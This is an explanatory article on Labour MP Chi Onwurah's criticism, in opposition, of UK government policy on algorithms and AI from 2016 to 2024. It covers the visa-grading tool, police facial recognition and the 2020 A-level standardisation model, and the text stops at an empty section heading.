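# Chi Onwurah's criticism of UK government policy on algorithms and AI in opposition, 2016 to 2024

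## Onwurah's posts in opposition and the government policy she opposed

Chi Onwurah is a British Labour politician and chartered engineer who has represented Newcastle upon Tyne in the House of Commons since 2010. Labour was in opposition for her first fourteen years as an MP, and from October 2010 she spoke for the party from its front bench, mostly on science, industry and digital policy. From 2016 she used her front-bench posts to press Conservative ministers about algorithms, and later about artificial intelligence (AI), asking who could inspect these systems and whether existing law was enough to control them. The ministers' position changed little over the period. They held that existing regulators should deal with AI under existing law, and that new legislation could wait until the risks were clearer.

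### An engineer on the front bench

Onwurah graduated in electrical engineering from Imperial College London in 1987. She then worked in hardware and software, product management and strategy for companies in the UK, France, the US, Nigeria and Denmark, according to *Chi Onwurah MP*, a profile by Cambridge University's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP). One of those jobs was a partnership in a consultancy that developed mobile phone markets in Nigeria and South Africa, according to Newcastle University's *Ms Chi Onwurah*. In 2004 she moved to Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, and became its head of telecoms technology. That job is probably the most relevant to her later criticism of government policy, because she spent six years working out what a new generation of networks meant for competition and regulation, at a regulator that could fine the companies it oversaw.

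Onwurah won her seat in May 2010 and then held junior opposition posts covering innovation and later the Cabinet Office, where her brief included open government. The dates of her later posts, given below, come from her profile on TheyWorkForYou, a website that tracks MPs.

| Dates | Shadow minister for |
|---|---|
| 18 September 2015 to 10 October 2016 | Business, Innovation and Skills |
| 18 September 2015 to 9 October 2016 | Culture, Media and Sport |
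| 10 October 2016 to 10 April 2020 | Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (industrial strategy) |
| 9 April 2020 to 30 May 2024 | Science, Research and Innovation |
| 10 April 2020 to 29 November 2021 | Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |

Other sources give her different titles. TechTarget's *Chi Onwurah* lists her as "shadow digital minister", while CSaP gives only the science title from April 2020. Both titles fit 2020 and 2021, when she held two briefs at once. TheyWorkForYou also lists a business, energy and industrial strategy post as one she still holds. This cannot be right, because the government abolished that department in February 2023 and Labour has been in power since July 2024. She has no ministerial job in the Labour government and has chaired the Commons science committee since September 2024.

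The double brief matters because the Office for AI, which ran AI policy, belonged jointly to the digital and business departments, according to DCMS's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021), a written statement to Parliament. Onwurah therefore covered both departments' AI policy for Labour until November 2021. After that she kept science but lost digital, and AI formally became mostly other people's responsibility. Lucy Powell led for Labour on digital policy from November 2021 to September 2023, with Alex Davies-Jones as the junior spokesperson on technology. In September 2023 Peter Kyle became shadow secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, and Matt Rodda took a new post for AI and intellectual property. Onwurah stayed on as science spokesperson in Kyle's team. A statement of "Labour's AI policy" from 2023 or 2024 may therefore be Powell's or Kyle's, and is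 evidence of Onwurah's views only if she made it too.

A shadow minister is an opposition MP appointed by their party to scrutinise one minister's area and speak for the party on it. She can question ministers, reply to them in debates, propose amendments to bills and announce what her party would do in government. She cannot make law or instruct a regulator, and a government with a majority can vote down whatever she proposes. Onwurah spoke from the front bench in a debate on AI and intellectual property. Under the rules given in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister has the last word in such debates and nobody can call a division, or formal vote. Her work in opposition is therefore better judged by whether her arguments were sound and whether ministers had an answer to them than by the laws she changed.

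### Algorithms, bias and transparency

An algorithm is a fixed set of steps that turns input data into a result, such as a grade, a ranking of job applicants or a match between two photographs. Most algorithms are uncontroversial. The political argument is about algorithmic decision-making, in which an organisation uses the result to make or largely settle a decision about a person, such as whether to offer them a loan or a job interview.

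Algorithmic bias means systematic errors or outcomes that fall more heavily on one group than on another. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020) names human bias that people carry over into the system as perhaps the largest cause. For example, if a firm that has mostly hired men builds a shortlisting tool from its hiring records, the tool may learn to favour men, though nobody programmed it to. Critics of algorithms sometimes overlook a caution from the centre's board that the evidence is "far less clear" on whether these tools are more biased than the people they replace. Showing that an algorithm is biased therefore does not by itself show that a human should do the job instead.

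Algorithmic transparency means disclosing where an organisation uses an algorithm, what data the algorithm uses and how it reaches its results. Who receives this information matters, because a company may refuse to publish its code but still let a regulator examine it in confidence.

AI is a narrower category than algorithms. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the UK government white paper that set out the policy proposals at the centre of the later dispute, defined AI by two traits. AI is adaptive, meaning that it works from patterns it has found in data, often ones people cannot easily make out, and autonomous, meaning that some systems make decisions without a human's express intent or continuing control. A formula whose every step officials wrote down in advance has little of either trait. A policy on AI can therefore miss many of the algorithms that make decisions about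 people, arguably including the one that produced A-level grades in England in 2020.

### An adviser, then a strategy

The first body that ministers created for these problems could only advise. The UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018) set out its terms in November 2018, after a consultation that drew over 100 responses. The centre was to find gaps in the rules on data and AI, agree good practice, and tell government where it should act. Its chair had to agree each year's work programme with the digital secretary. The first chair, Roger Taylor, also chaired Ofqual, the exams regulator.

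Most respondents agreed that the centre should not be a regulator, but many wanted Parliament to give it a basis in statute, and some suggested giving it the power to request information. The UK government said it would provide the statute "at the earliest appropriate opportunity", after an interim period, but never did. By February 2024 the centre was a directorate of the science department, and ministers renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

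Onwurah could cite the 2020 review by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in support of disclosure, though ministers could cite it against a new regulator. The centre's board urged a "mandatory transparency obligation" on all public bodies whose algorithms have a significant influence on significant decisions about individuals. Each body would have to publish how it came to use the algorithm, what type it was, what part it played in the decision and what steps the body had taken to treat people fairly. The board saw no need yet for a new regulator or a new act of Parliament to deal with algorithmic bias, but it expected that the law would need to be reviewed as the use of algorithms grew.

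The National AI Strategy followed on 22 September 2021. It was a ten-year plan with three pillars: investment in skills, data and computing power; the spread of AI to every sector and region; and a system of governance that would be "pro-innovation" and protect the public. Most of this is industrial policy. On governance, the government had agreed with the House of Lords in 2018 that "blanket" regulation of AI would be inappropriate at that stage, and in the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) ministers gave four reasons for leaving the work to the regulators of each sector:

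- Many harms from AI are older harms in a new form, so it is hard to say where the AI part begins.
- Uses differ so much that the detail has to be worked out case by case, whatever a general law says.
- Regulators had already started, and could move faster than anyone could agree a regime for every sector.
- The effects of AI come mixed with those of other changes, such as mobile working and the dominance of large platforms.

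The second argument is hard to dispute. A lending model and a diagnostic tool go wrong in different ways, so a single statute could set few useful rules for both. That is a reason to leave the detailed rules to regulators, but it does not count against a short general law requiring each regulator to write them.

Ministers also conceded that the sector approach had problems. Regulators might contradict one another, their remits overlapped, and some issues could fall outside all of them. The government left open whether the approach was still adequate and promised an answer in a white paper in early 2022. That answer was likely to favour light regulation, since Chris Philp, the digital minister, wanted to keep "regulatory intervention to a minimum", as the industry association techUK (2021) reported.

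### The white paper of March 2023

The white paper came out on 29 March 2023, about a year late, under Michelle Donelan, the science secretary. Its foundation is a set of five principles for anyone who develops or uses AI:

- Safety: a system should be secure and work reliably for as long as it is in use.
- Transparency: people should be able to learn when and why an organisation uses AI and, as far as the risk warrants, how the system reaches its results.
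- Fairness: a system should not discriminate unfairly or undermine anyone's legal rights.
- Accountability: it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage.
- Redress: people should be able to challenge a harmful decision.

The government then asked existing regulators to apply these principles, such as the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data and the Financial Conduct Authority for banks and insurers. Each would decide what a principle meant in its own field and issue guidance. Ministers ruled out a dedicated AI regulator because they thought it would cause "complexity and confusion" and conflict with the existing ones.

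At first the principles would have no legal force. Regulators would apply them at their own discretion, using their existing powers. After a trial period, and "when parliamentary time allows", the UK government expected to require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, unless monitoring showed that the system worked without such a duty. A regulator would then have had to show that it had considered each principle, but could still have decided that its sector needed no action. The duty would have applied to regulators, not companies, so even the white paper's firmest measure would not have created new binding duties that a company could be penalised for breaking.

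The last element was a group of central functions inside government. Officials would monitor whether the framework was working, keep a register of AI risks across the economy, look out for new ones, and support "sandboxes" in which firms could test products with regulators' help. These functions were meant to cover gaps between regulators' remits.

The government illustrated the scheme with an invented firm, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists job applicants and may discriminate against groups that employers have seldom hired. Ministers would encourage the regulators for equality, data protection and employment agencies to write joint guidance on what such a firm should disclose, how it should test for bias and how candidates could complain. The firm would follow the guidance. If it did not, a rejected candidate could still sue under the Equality Act 2010, but the government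 said its approach "will not create new rights or new routes to redress at this stage".

Ministers accepted that AI could amplify discrimination and endanger safety, and that people would not adopt a technology they distrusted. But they argued that early legislation might burden businesses, especially the small firms that make up most of the digital sector, and might be out of date by the time it took effect. They relied on a review by Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, which had warned against rushed regulation. In *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper*, Donelan (2023) drew a "stark contrast" between the government's approach and "rigid approaches taken elsewhere".

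The argument about timing was strong in March 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old and the European Union was having to rework its 2021 draft AI Act to cover general-purpose models like it. The case for relying on regulators was weaker. The government itself said that some regulators had little AI expertise, and that some had said they lacked the statutory basis to consider the principles at all. Onwurah later attacked the white paper over much the same gap.

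The white paper did not address the balance between AI developers and the writers, musicians and artists whose work they copy. Automated decisions were also handled separately, in the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, the only bill on the subject then before Parliament, which would have loosened the rules. Data protection law broadly prohibited significant decisions made by a machine alone. The bill would have turned that prohibition into what Donelan called "a right to specific safeguards", such as the chance to ask for a human to step in. It fell when Parliament closed for the 2024 election.

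### The response of February 2024

On 6 February 2024 the UK government published its conclusions from the consultation in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). It kept the framework non-statutory, although many respondents had seen benefits in a duty on regulators. Most of the new measures were meant to increase capacity. Regulators would share £10 million to build their AI skills, and some had until 30 April to publish their plans. The government's AI staff had already grown from about 20 in February 2023 to over 160 by the end of that year. The government also required all its departments to use a standard form for recording algorithms, and planned to extend this to the wider public sector "over time". The requirement was narrower than the one the centre's board had recommended more than three years earlier.

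The larger change concerned the most capable general-purpose models, which underlie chatbots and many other products. For these models, ministers argued against their own framework, which regulated AI by use. That approach works when each use has a regulator. But businesses can build one general-purpose model into recruitment, health care and much else, so that a single flaw does harm in all of them, and no one regulator is responsible for the model itself. Liability also tends to fall on the wrong party. The UK government gave the hypothetical example of an accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool built on a foreign developer's biased model. A rejected candidate can usually claim only against the accountancy firm, which is least able to find or fix the fault.

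Until then the government had relied on voluntary commitments. Seven leading AI companies had published safety policies at its request before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and some had agreed to let a new state body, the AI Safety Institute, test their models. Ministers now doubted that the voluntary approach would last, because companies competing to release stronger models might not keep commitments that slowed them down. They therefore argued that the few leading developers should in future have binding duties, which could cover risk management, corporate governance and openness about training data. The duties would apply to developers whose models passed certain thresholds, which ministers thought they could base on both the computing power used in training and tests of what the models could do.

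The government would legislate only if existing safeguards were no longer adequate, if voluntary measures looked unlikely to work for every relevant company, if existing legal powers could not fill the gap, and if it had found a targeted remedy that would not unduly dampen innovation or competition. Ministers would judge when all these conditions were met. But they now wrote that AI "will ultimately require legislative action in every country", a marked change from keeping intervention to a minimum. They now disagreed with supporters of binding rules for the most powerful models largely about timing, but had hardly changed their position on ordinary systems, such as those that sort job applicants or price insurance. They left office in July 2024 without having introduced a bill on either kind of system.

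## Her early calls to open algorithms to regulators, 2016 to January 2020

On 21 July 2016, Onwurah (2016) asked ministers in *2016 Parliamentary Question to the Department for Culture, Media and Sport* how adequate and effective the rules on algorithms were for Facebook, Google and other online platforms. Matt Hancock, the digital minister, answered that a government report already provided an assessment. That report was about distributed ledgers, the shared databases behind Bitcoin, which have nothing to do with how a platform ranks posts or search results. More relevantly, he said that the Data Protection Act 1998 gave people some rights over automated decisions and that the government was reviewing whether its rules still suited the digital age. But those rights are of little use to someone who does not know that an algorithm was involved, and Hancock did not name a regulator that was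 checking on people's behalf.

### The argument of December 2016

Onwurah returned to the subject that December as shadow minister for industrial strategy, in a letter to the Observer and an interview with the Guardian. Labour was about to consult on industrial policy, and she expected the consultation to cover algorithms and data rights. IBTimes UK's *Labour calls for more scrutiny and greater transparency of tech firms* quotes her as saying that "the outcomes of algorithms are regulated", because the companies that use them must obey employment and competition law. But regulators struggle to enforce that law, she argued, because they cannot see the algorithms. She said government should be "opening up algorithms to regulation".

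This argument requires no new rule about what an algorithm may do. An employer may not reject women for being women, whether a manager or a program makes the decision, and on Onwurah's account the difficulty is detecting when a program does so. She also rejected the companies' defence that their results only reflect society, and wanted laws to give consumers more ownership of their data.

The proposal was poorly received online. Silicon UK's *Labour Ridiculed For Wanting To Regulate Algorithms* quotes one reader who called the matter a "non-issue" that would vanish if people understood search engines, and another who foresaw "all sorts of idiocy" from applying legislation to software. Neither comment deals with enforcement, and an employer's duty not to discriminate applies whether or not the public understands Google.

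A more serious objection was that algorithms are trade secrets, the "secret sauce" of technology companies. Business Insider's *Labour wants tech firms like Google and Facebook to disclose* repeated the Guardian's comparison with ordering Coca-Cola to share its recipe. This is a fair objection to publishing algorithms but a weak one to letting regulators inspect them, since a food inspector can test a drink and keep the results confidential. Onwurah's quoted words were about opening algorithms to regulation, though IBTimes UK reported them as a call to make the algorithms public.

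Sophos News' *Lawmaker urges regulating Facebook and Google's algorithms* pointed out that websites would exploit Google's ranking rules if they knew them. Much the same answer applies here, since websites could not exploit rules that only a regulator had seen. Sophos News also objected that the rules change all the time, so that regulating them is like "nailing jelly to a wall", and that UK law has little power over global companies. The objection about constant change is the hardest to answer, because a single inspection would soon be out of date. A regulator would need continuing access or repeated tests, and the staff to carry them out.

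### Would seeing the code be enough?

How much a regulator can learn from code depends on the type of algorithm. If people wrote every rule, the code contains the whole method, and a reader can check whether it uses something it should not, such as an applicant's nationality. A machine-learning system derives its rules from data, so its code reveals little about how it will treat a particular group. The Royal Statistical Society told MPs in *RSS evidence on the use of algorithms in decision making* (2017) that without the training data, people may be unable to reproduce the process behind a decision, and therefore unable to contest it.

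ITPro's *Should algorithms be regulated?* put Onwurah's idea to two academics at the London School of Economics. Nick Couldry thought accountability mattered more than transparency, because lay people may not understand an algorithm even after someone explains it. Alison Powell thought regulators might need the training data as well. She said checking outcomes afterwards is possible but difficult with machine learning, where the results may drift from what the developer first claimed. She pointed to computer scientists' proposal to make processing steps more regular so that auditors could check them for discrimination.

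Even so, testing outcomes is probably the better starting point. A regulator that wants to know whether a recruitment tool disadvantages women can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the results, without reading any code. But the regulator needs the company's cooperation, or a legal power to compel it. A witness told MPs that regulators would need standards for systems to meet, powers to demand access and information, and the capacity for audits that include interviewing staff. On this view, Onwurah had identified a real gap in enforcement, but regulators would need more than "seeing the algorithm" to fill it.

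### The "code-makers" and the government's reply to MPs, 2018

Early in 2018, Onwurah criticised ministers' attitude to technology more broadly in *The Government is replacing an infatuation with the money-makers*. She argued that governments from the 1980s to the 2000s had failed to challenge finance because the complexity of derivatives and hedge funds blinded them, and that ministers now had an "infatuation with the code-makers" instead. Whenever their industrial strategy mentioned regulation, it was to reduce, simplify or cut it, though in her view good regulation could increase competition and protect small firms. The comparison with finance is a useful warning against deferring to experts who have something to sell, but she gave no evidence in the article for her claim that the economic consequences "may be just as dire".

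She was more specific at a fringe event on AI in financial services, probably in the same year. She said that algorithms "automate and industrialise bias" and that the bias is often in the training data. According to the Chartered Insurance Institute's *AI advances could help empower the financially excluded*, she urged firms to give regulators access to their algorithms. She also saw a case for sharing "the principles or some of the workings" more widely, comparing this to open-source software, which improves because many people test it. Wider sharing goes further than her 2016 position and is more open to the objection about gaming, because a borrower who knows how a lender scores applications can make a weak application look stronger as well as correct a real mistake.

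MPs of several parties were asking for similar things. In May 2018 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Algorithms in decision-making* recommended that algorithms affecting the public be transparent by default. The committee wanted the government to publish a list of the algorithms with significant effects used in central government and to name a minister to oversee them. It also wanted the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the data protection regulator to examine how people could challenge decisions and seek redress. Where an algorithm might seriously harm people, the committee favoured an explanation of the decision and as much transparency as possible.

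The government replied on 10 September 2018. It agreed to keep opening public data to developers and accepted many of the tasks proposed for the centre. But as Civil Service World's *Government snubs call for algorithms 'right to explanation'* reported, the government did not commit to the list, said nothing about the minister, and indicated no plans for a legally binding right to challenge algorithmic decisions. Computer Weekly's *Government positive to Science and Technology Committee’s report on algorithms* (2018) called the response "overwhelmingly positive". Both readings are defensible, since ministers had agreed to most of what would help developers but little that would bind the government.

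### The visa algorithm and the demand for regulation, 2019

In June 2019 the Financial Times revealed that the Home Office was using an algorithm to grade visa applicants red, amber or green by their supposed risk. Ten days later Onwurah (2019), in *2019 Speech on Visa Processing*, put eleven questions to the government in the Commons, including who had built the tool, what redress applicants had and which regulator was responsible. The Home Office had refused to give details of how the tool worked, but maintained that a human checked every case and that the grade did not affect the decision. Onwurah called this "the most ridiculous justification for algorithmic decision making ever". She argued that officers who see a red grade may look for reasons to confirm it. Officers also had targets of up to 60 decisions a day, about eight minutes each in an eight-hour shift.

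Caroline Nokes, the immigration minister, gave a fuller answer than Hancock had. In *2019 Speech on Visa Processing*, Nokes (2019) described the tool as an automated flowchart of yes/no questions that used no machine learning and allocated applications to staff but did not decide them. She cited a 2017 inspection that had raised no concern about refusals caused by the grading, and had found that over 51% of the applications marked for more scrutiny succeeded. That figure is less reassuring beside the success rate for all visa applications, which she put at about nine in ten for 2018. The tool may simply have picked out weaker applications, but the grade may also have influenced officers' decisions. Nokes accepted that bias can exist when a narrow group of people designs algorithms, but she passed the question of regulation to other departments and did not name a responsible regulator.

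On 4 July Onwurah asked the digital secretary, Jeremy Wright, what he was doing about inappropriate uses of algorithms. Hansard's *Parliamentary Debates* (2019) records his reply that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was reviewing bias and would make recommendations early the next year, after which ministers would decide what to do. She objected to "another review", said the government was behind even Google and Facebook in calling for regulation, and asked for rules to protect citizens. Wright answered that Britain led the world in this field and that the online harms white paper would produce regulation. But the white paper was about harmful material on internet platforms and would not have covered a visa algorithm or a recruitment tool.

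As an alternative, Onwurah proposed a digital Bill of Rights that included a right to "fair and equal treatment by algorithms". She did not define fair treatment or say who would enforce the right. In 2016 she had said that employment and competition law covered the outcomes of algorithms, but in the visa speech she attributed that argument to companies and said there was "no regulatory framework" against bias. Her earlier account was more accurate, as the end of the visa tool showed. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool under the Equality Act 2010, and in August 2020 the Home Office withdrew it before a court could rule. HuffPost UK reported that the department still denied racial discrimination but would disregard nationality while it redesigned the process. Existing law was therefore enough to end the tool's use, but only after a charity sued,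 and more than a year after Onwurah had asked which regulator was in charge.

### How bias gets into an algorithm

Onwurah attributed bias to training data and to design, including the choice of what information to use. In the visa speech, she described an automated check on whether EU citizens lived in Britain. It used tax and benefit records but left out child benefit and tax credits, which women receive more often. The check was therefore more likely to miss women's evidence of residence, and could do so without anyone intending it. A designer can also leave out race but still use nationality, which is often a proxy for race.

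Choosing an algorithm's goal is also part of designing it. Onwurah gave the example of a dating algorithm that favoured short relationships because they brought in repeat business. She presented this as a problem with the data, but the data may have been accurate. The fault was a company's decision to pursue income rather than lasting matches, and more data would not have corrected it.

Training data can reflect past prejudice, as with the shortlisting tool built on a firm's hiring records. It can also contain too few examples of some group. A face-matching system trained mostly on white faces may be worse at telling Black faces apart, and so produce more false matches for Black people.

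Suppose, to illustrate the effect of such a difference, that police cameras scan a crowd of 100,000 people, none of whom is wanted. The software falsely matches 0.5% of the 10,000 people who belong to a minority, producing 50 false alerts, and 0.1% of the other 90,000, producing 90. The minority makes up a tenth of the crowd but accounts for over a third of the false alerts, and officers are five times as likely to stop each of its members by mistake. The supplier could still truthfully advertise that the software is right about more than 99.8% of the crowd.

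### The facial recognition exchange of January 2020

On 27 January 2020 the Commons debated live facial recognition, which compares faces on camera with a police watchlist. Onwurah told Kit Malthouse, the policing minister, that the technology automates the prejudices of its designers and the limits of its data. "If it is not diverse by design, it will be unequal by outcome", she said, and asked what minimum standards he would set before police forces adopted it. Malthouse named none in his reply (Parallel Parliament, *Automated Facial Recognition Surveillance*, 2020). He said that the trials so far had produced no evidence of a disproportionate effect, that the technology might help to catch a child's killer, and that the Metropolitan Police would publish the results of every deployment. Richard Fuller, a Conservative MP, said that Onwurah had made an important point.

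Onwurah's slogan was too sweeping, because a diverse team can train a system on poor data, and a team of similar people can find and correct a bias if it tests for one. But her question about standards was good, and a court soon exposed the weakness in Malthouse's answer.

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had challenged South Wales Police over its trials of the technology. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales*, which the Court of Appeal decided in August 2020, the force relied on an officer's review of 290 alerts. Of these, 208 were false, and 98.5% of the false alerts were for white people, so the officer saw no sign of bias. The judges found this insufficient because he did not know how many people of each group had walked past the cameras. He could not count them because the system deleted almost every face that did not match. In the invented crowd above, a list of alerts would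 likewise show 90 errors for the majority and 50 for the minority, and an officer with only that list might conclude that the majority was worse affected. Publishing the results of each deployment, as Malthouse promised, does not solve this problem.

The court held that the force had broken its equality duty, which requires public authorities to find out how a policy may affect different groups. The force had never checked the software for bias, and having a human reviewer did not excuse that. The manufacturer had refused to release details of its training data, which the judges thought commercially understandable but no defence for the police. The ruling largely answers the Coca-Cola objection where a public body is the customer, because the body must obtain adequate evidence about the product even if the supplier wants to keep details secret. The duty does not extend to an ordinary private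 employer or shop. Malthouse was not wrong about the evidence he had, however, since the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales Press Summary* (2020) notes that there was no clear evidence that this software was biased.

### What later tests found

Whether facial recognition is biased depends on the system and on how the police set it. The software scores how alike two faces are and reports a match above a chosen threshold, so a lower threshold finds more suspects but makes more mistakes. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the live system used by the Metropolitan Police. According to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge, false matches were very rare at a threshold of 0.6 or above, with no statistically significant difference by race, age or gender. False matches became more common at 0.58 and 0.56, and Biometric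 Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reported a significant imbalance against Black people.

The laboratory found much larger differences than in the invented crowd when it tested the tool that police forces use to search for a suspect's face among more than 19 million custody photographs. In results published in December 2025, the rate of false matches at a lower setting was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to the AI Incident Database. The rate for Black people was more than 130 times the rate for white people. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias. But in November 2026 police inspectors still reported that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition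 Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some investigators had not known that a match was only a lead and needed further checks.

These findings support Onwurah's complaint that regulators could not see what they were supposed to regulate. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had only just learned of the bias, despite "regular engagement" with the Home Office and the police. However, it had lacked test results, which access to the source code alone might not have provided. The police's use of the software was also part of the problem. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had successfully pressed to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.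 In November 2026 the Labour government announced new laws on police facial recognition and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

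## The A-level grading algorithm of 2020

A levels, usually sat at 18, are the exams that decide most university places in England. On 18 March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, then directed Ofqual to arrange calculated grades and keep overall results close to those of earlier years. Ofqual built the standardisation model, an algorithm that turned teachers' rankings and schools' past results into grades. It affected hundreds of thousands of people at once. Onwurah had been asking ministers about such systems since 2016.

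### How the model worked

Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. It relied mainly on the rankings, because research suggested that teachers are better at comparing pupils than at forecasting grades. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had forecast how their pupils would do on a good day. According to Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020), awarding the teachers' grades would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Some schools had also graded more generously than others, so using the teachers' grades would have been unfair to pupils at stricter schools.

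The model therefore predicted a spread of grades for each school in each subject, and exam boards handed those grades out in the order of the teachers' ranking. The formula, simplified here by leaving out the labels for grade and school, comes from Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020):

P = c + r(q − p)

Exam boards worked this out once for every grade at every school. The symbols mean:

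- P: the predicted share of the school's 2020 pupils with that grade or better.
- c: the share of its pupils who achieved this in the subject over the previous three years.
- q: the share of its 2020 pupils who would achieve it if they did as well as pupils across the country with similar results at GCSE, the exams taken at 16.
- p: the same estimate for the school's past pupils.
- r: the share of pupils whose GCSE results the exam boards could trace, using the lower of the past and 2020 figures.

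The prediction therefore rises if this year's pupils did better at GCSE than their predecessors, and the adjustment shrinks if many records are missing. In Ofqual's own example, 6.7% of a school's past pupils had an A*. The A* rate expected from GCSE results was 6.5% for the 2020 pupils and 5.2% for the earlier ones. With r at 0.89, the prediction was 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2), or 7.9%. A class of 35 therefore got three A*s, instead of the two that past results alone would have given. The pupil ranked last got a U, a fail.

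Exam boards then put all pupils on a national scale of marks and moved the grade boundaries to bring each subject's results close to a national prediction. This could change the grade of a pupil near a boundary, but not the order of pupils within a school.

Past results are a poor guide when a school enters few pupils, so Ofqual made an exception for small classes. It averaged the number of pupils in 2020 and the number in the past data using the harmonic mean, which stays closer to the smaller number. If this average was below 5, pupils received their teachers' grades. Between 5 and 15, the model blended those grades with the prediction, and above 15 it used only the prediction. The thresholds applied to this average, though MPs later spoke as if they applied to class size. For a class that stayed the same size for all four years, the average was one and a half times the class size. Such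 a class benefited from the exception if it had fewer than ten pupils, and kept its teachers' grades unaltered if it had three or fewer.

### An example with 20 pupils

Suppose a school enters 20 pupils for a subject, having entered 60 over the previous three years. Of those 60, 10% got an A, 30% a B, 40% a C and 20% a D. The new pupils' GCSE results are like those of the earlier ones, so q − p is zero and there is no adjustment. The harmonic mean used for the small-class rule is 30, so the teachers' grades do not count.

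The model gives the class two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. The best pupil gets an A even if every teacher at the school expected an A*, because nobody there had achieved an A* in three years. The national adjustment could have raised this grade to an A* only by lowering the boundary by a quarter of a grade, from 600 marks to the pupil's 575 on Ofqual's scale, which has 100 marks to a grade. At a school that entered two pupils a year, the same pupil would have received the teachers' A*.

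### The grades it produced

Of 718,276 A-level entries, 39.1% received a lower grade than teachers had submitted, 58.7% the same grade and 2.2% a higher one. Most of the reductions were by one grade. Even so, results were better than in 2019, and the share of grades at A or above rose by 2.4 percentage points.

The small-class exception spread this increase unevenly. Independent (fee-paying) schools gained 4.7 percentage points at A or above, comprehensives 2.0, and sixth-form and further education colleges 0.3. Among pupils with GCSE records, the share of A*s in Latin, which is often taught in very small classes, was 19.2 points above the national prediction, compared with 0.2 in mathematics. Ofqual had foreseen some of this, but decided that keeping national results down by grading pupils in larger classes more severely would be worse.

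Whether the model was harsh on poorer pupils depends on the comparison. Early in August, before the results, Kate Green, Labour's shadow education secretary, had warned that it would be. She cited Scotland, where a similar exercise had lowered 15.2% of results in the poorest communities and 6.9% in the richest, as The Independent reported. For England, Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) divides pupils into thirds by an index of deprivation:

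| Share of entries (%) | 2019 results | Teachers' grades, 2020 | Model's grades, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or above, poorest third | 19.97 | 31.35 | 20.96 |
| A or above, richest third | 27.55 | 39.72 | 28.28 |
| C or above, poorest third | 72.64 | 85.02 | 74.60 |
| C or above, richest third | 80.29 | 89.30 | 80.96 |

The model lowered the share of grades at C or above by 10.4 percentage points from teachers' estimates for the poorest third of pupils, and by 8.3 points for the richest third. At A or above, the reduction was slightly larger for the richest third. The poorest third still did better than in 2019 at both levels, and the gap between rich and poor narrowed a little. Ofqual cautioned that teachers tend to overestimate disadvantaged pupils' grades more, so a larger reduction for them does not prove bias.

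Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, overstated his case when he told MPs that poorer pupils did better with standardisation than without it (the Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020)). In percentage points, this is true at A or above, where the gap between richer and poorer pupils was 7.3 points under the model and 8.4 under the teachers' grades. At C or above, however, the model widened the gap from 4.3 points to 6.4. Later in the hearing he limited the claim to "strong candidates", which fits the figures better.

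Ofqual tested the model's accuracy by using it to predict the 2019 grades, which were already known. In 51 of 55 subjects, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the real result, excluding schools with fewer than ten entrants. This is a loose test, because a prediction of A, B or C counts as a success for a pupil who earned a B. Teachers had not ranked their pupils in 2019, so Ofqual ranked them by their exam marks instead. George Constantinides, a professor of digital computation at Imperial College London, said in comments published by the Science Media Centre that this led to overestimates of accuracy. The objection is sound, because the test used information from the exams that the model was supposed to replace. Ofqual acknowledged that its accuracy figures assumed correct rankings.

 

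### Onwurah's letter and the August reversal

Schools gave out the results on 13 August 2020, and Onwurah wrote to Boris Johnson the same day, according to ITV News' *Newcastle MP writes to Prime Minister over 'unfair' A-Level results* (2020). Students and parents in Newcastle had complained to her about results cut by up to three grades. Cuts that large affected about 0.2% of entries. In her statement, *Newcastle MP writes to PM over unfair A Level results* (2020), she objected that the algorithm "takes no account of individual achievements" or of better teaching in particular subjects, such as physics.

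The point about teaching was correct, since a school got credit if its new physics pupils had better GCSE results than the previous ones, but not if it had started teaching physics better. The point about individual achievement was slightly overstated, because a pupil's work could influence the teachers' ranking. But in a large class, the ranking only determined which pupils got which of the available grades.

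The policy collapsed within four days. Williamson had announced that pupils could appeal on the strength of mock exams. On Saturday 15 August Ofqual published rules for these appeals, which Taylor said it had agreed with the education department, but took them down that night after Williamson objected. On Sunday Ofqual decided to use the teachers' grades instead, and Ofqual (2020) announced the change on Monday 17 August. Pupils received the teachers' grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). The share of A*s rose to 14.3%, nearly double that of 2019, according to HEPI's *How might Ofqual have avoided this turmoil?* The best pupil in the class of 20 could now have an A*, but pupils whose teachers had graded cautiously were no longer protected against more generous grading at other schools.

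### "Neither biology nor astrology"

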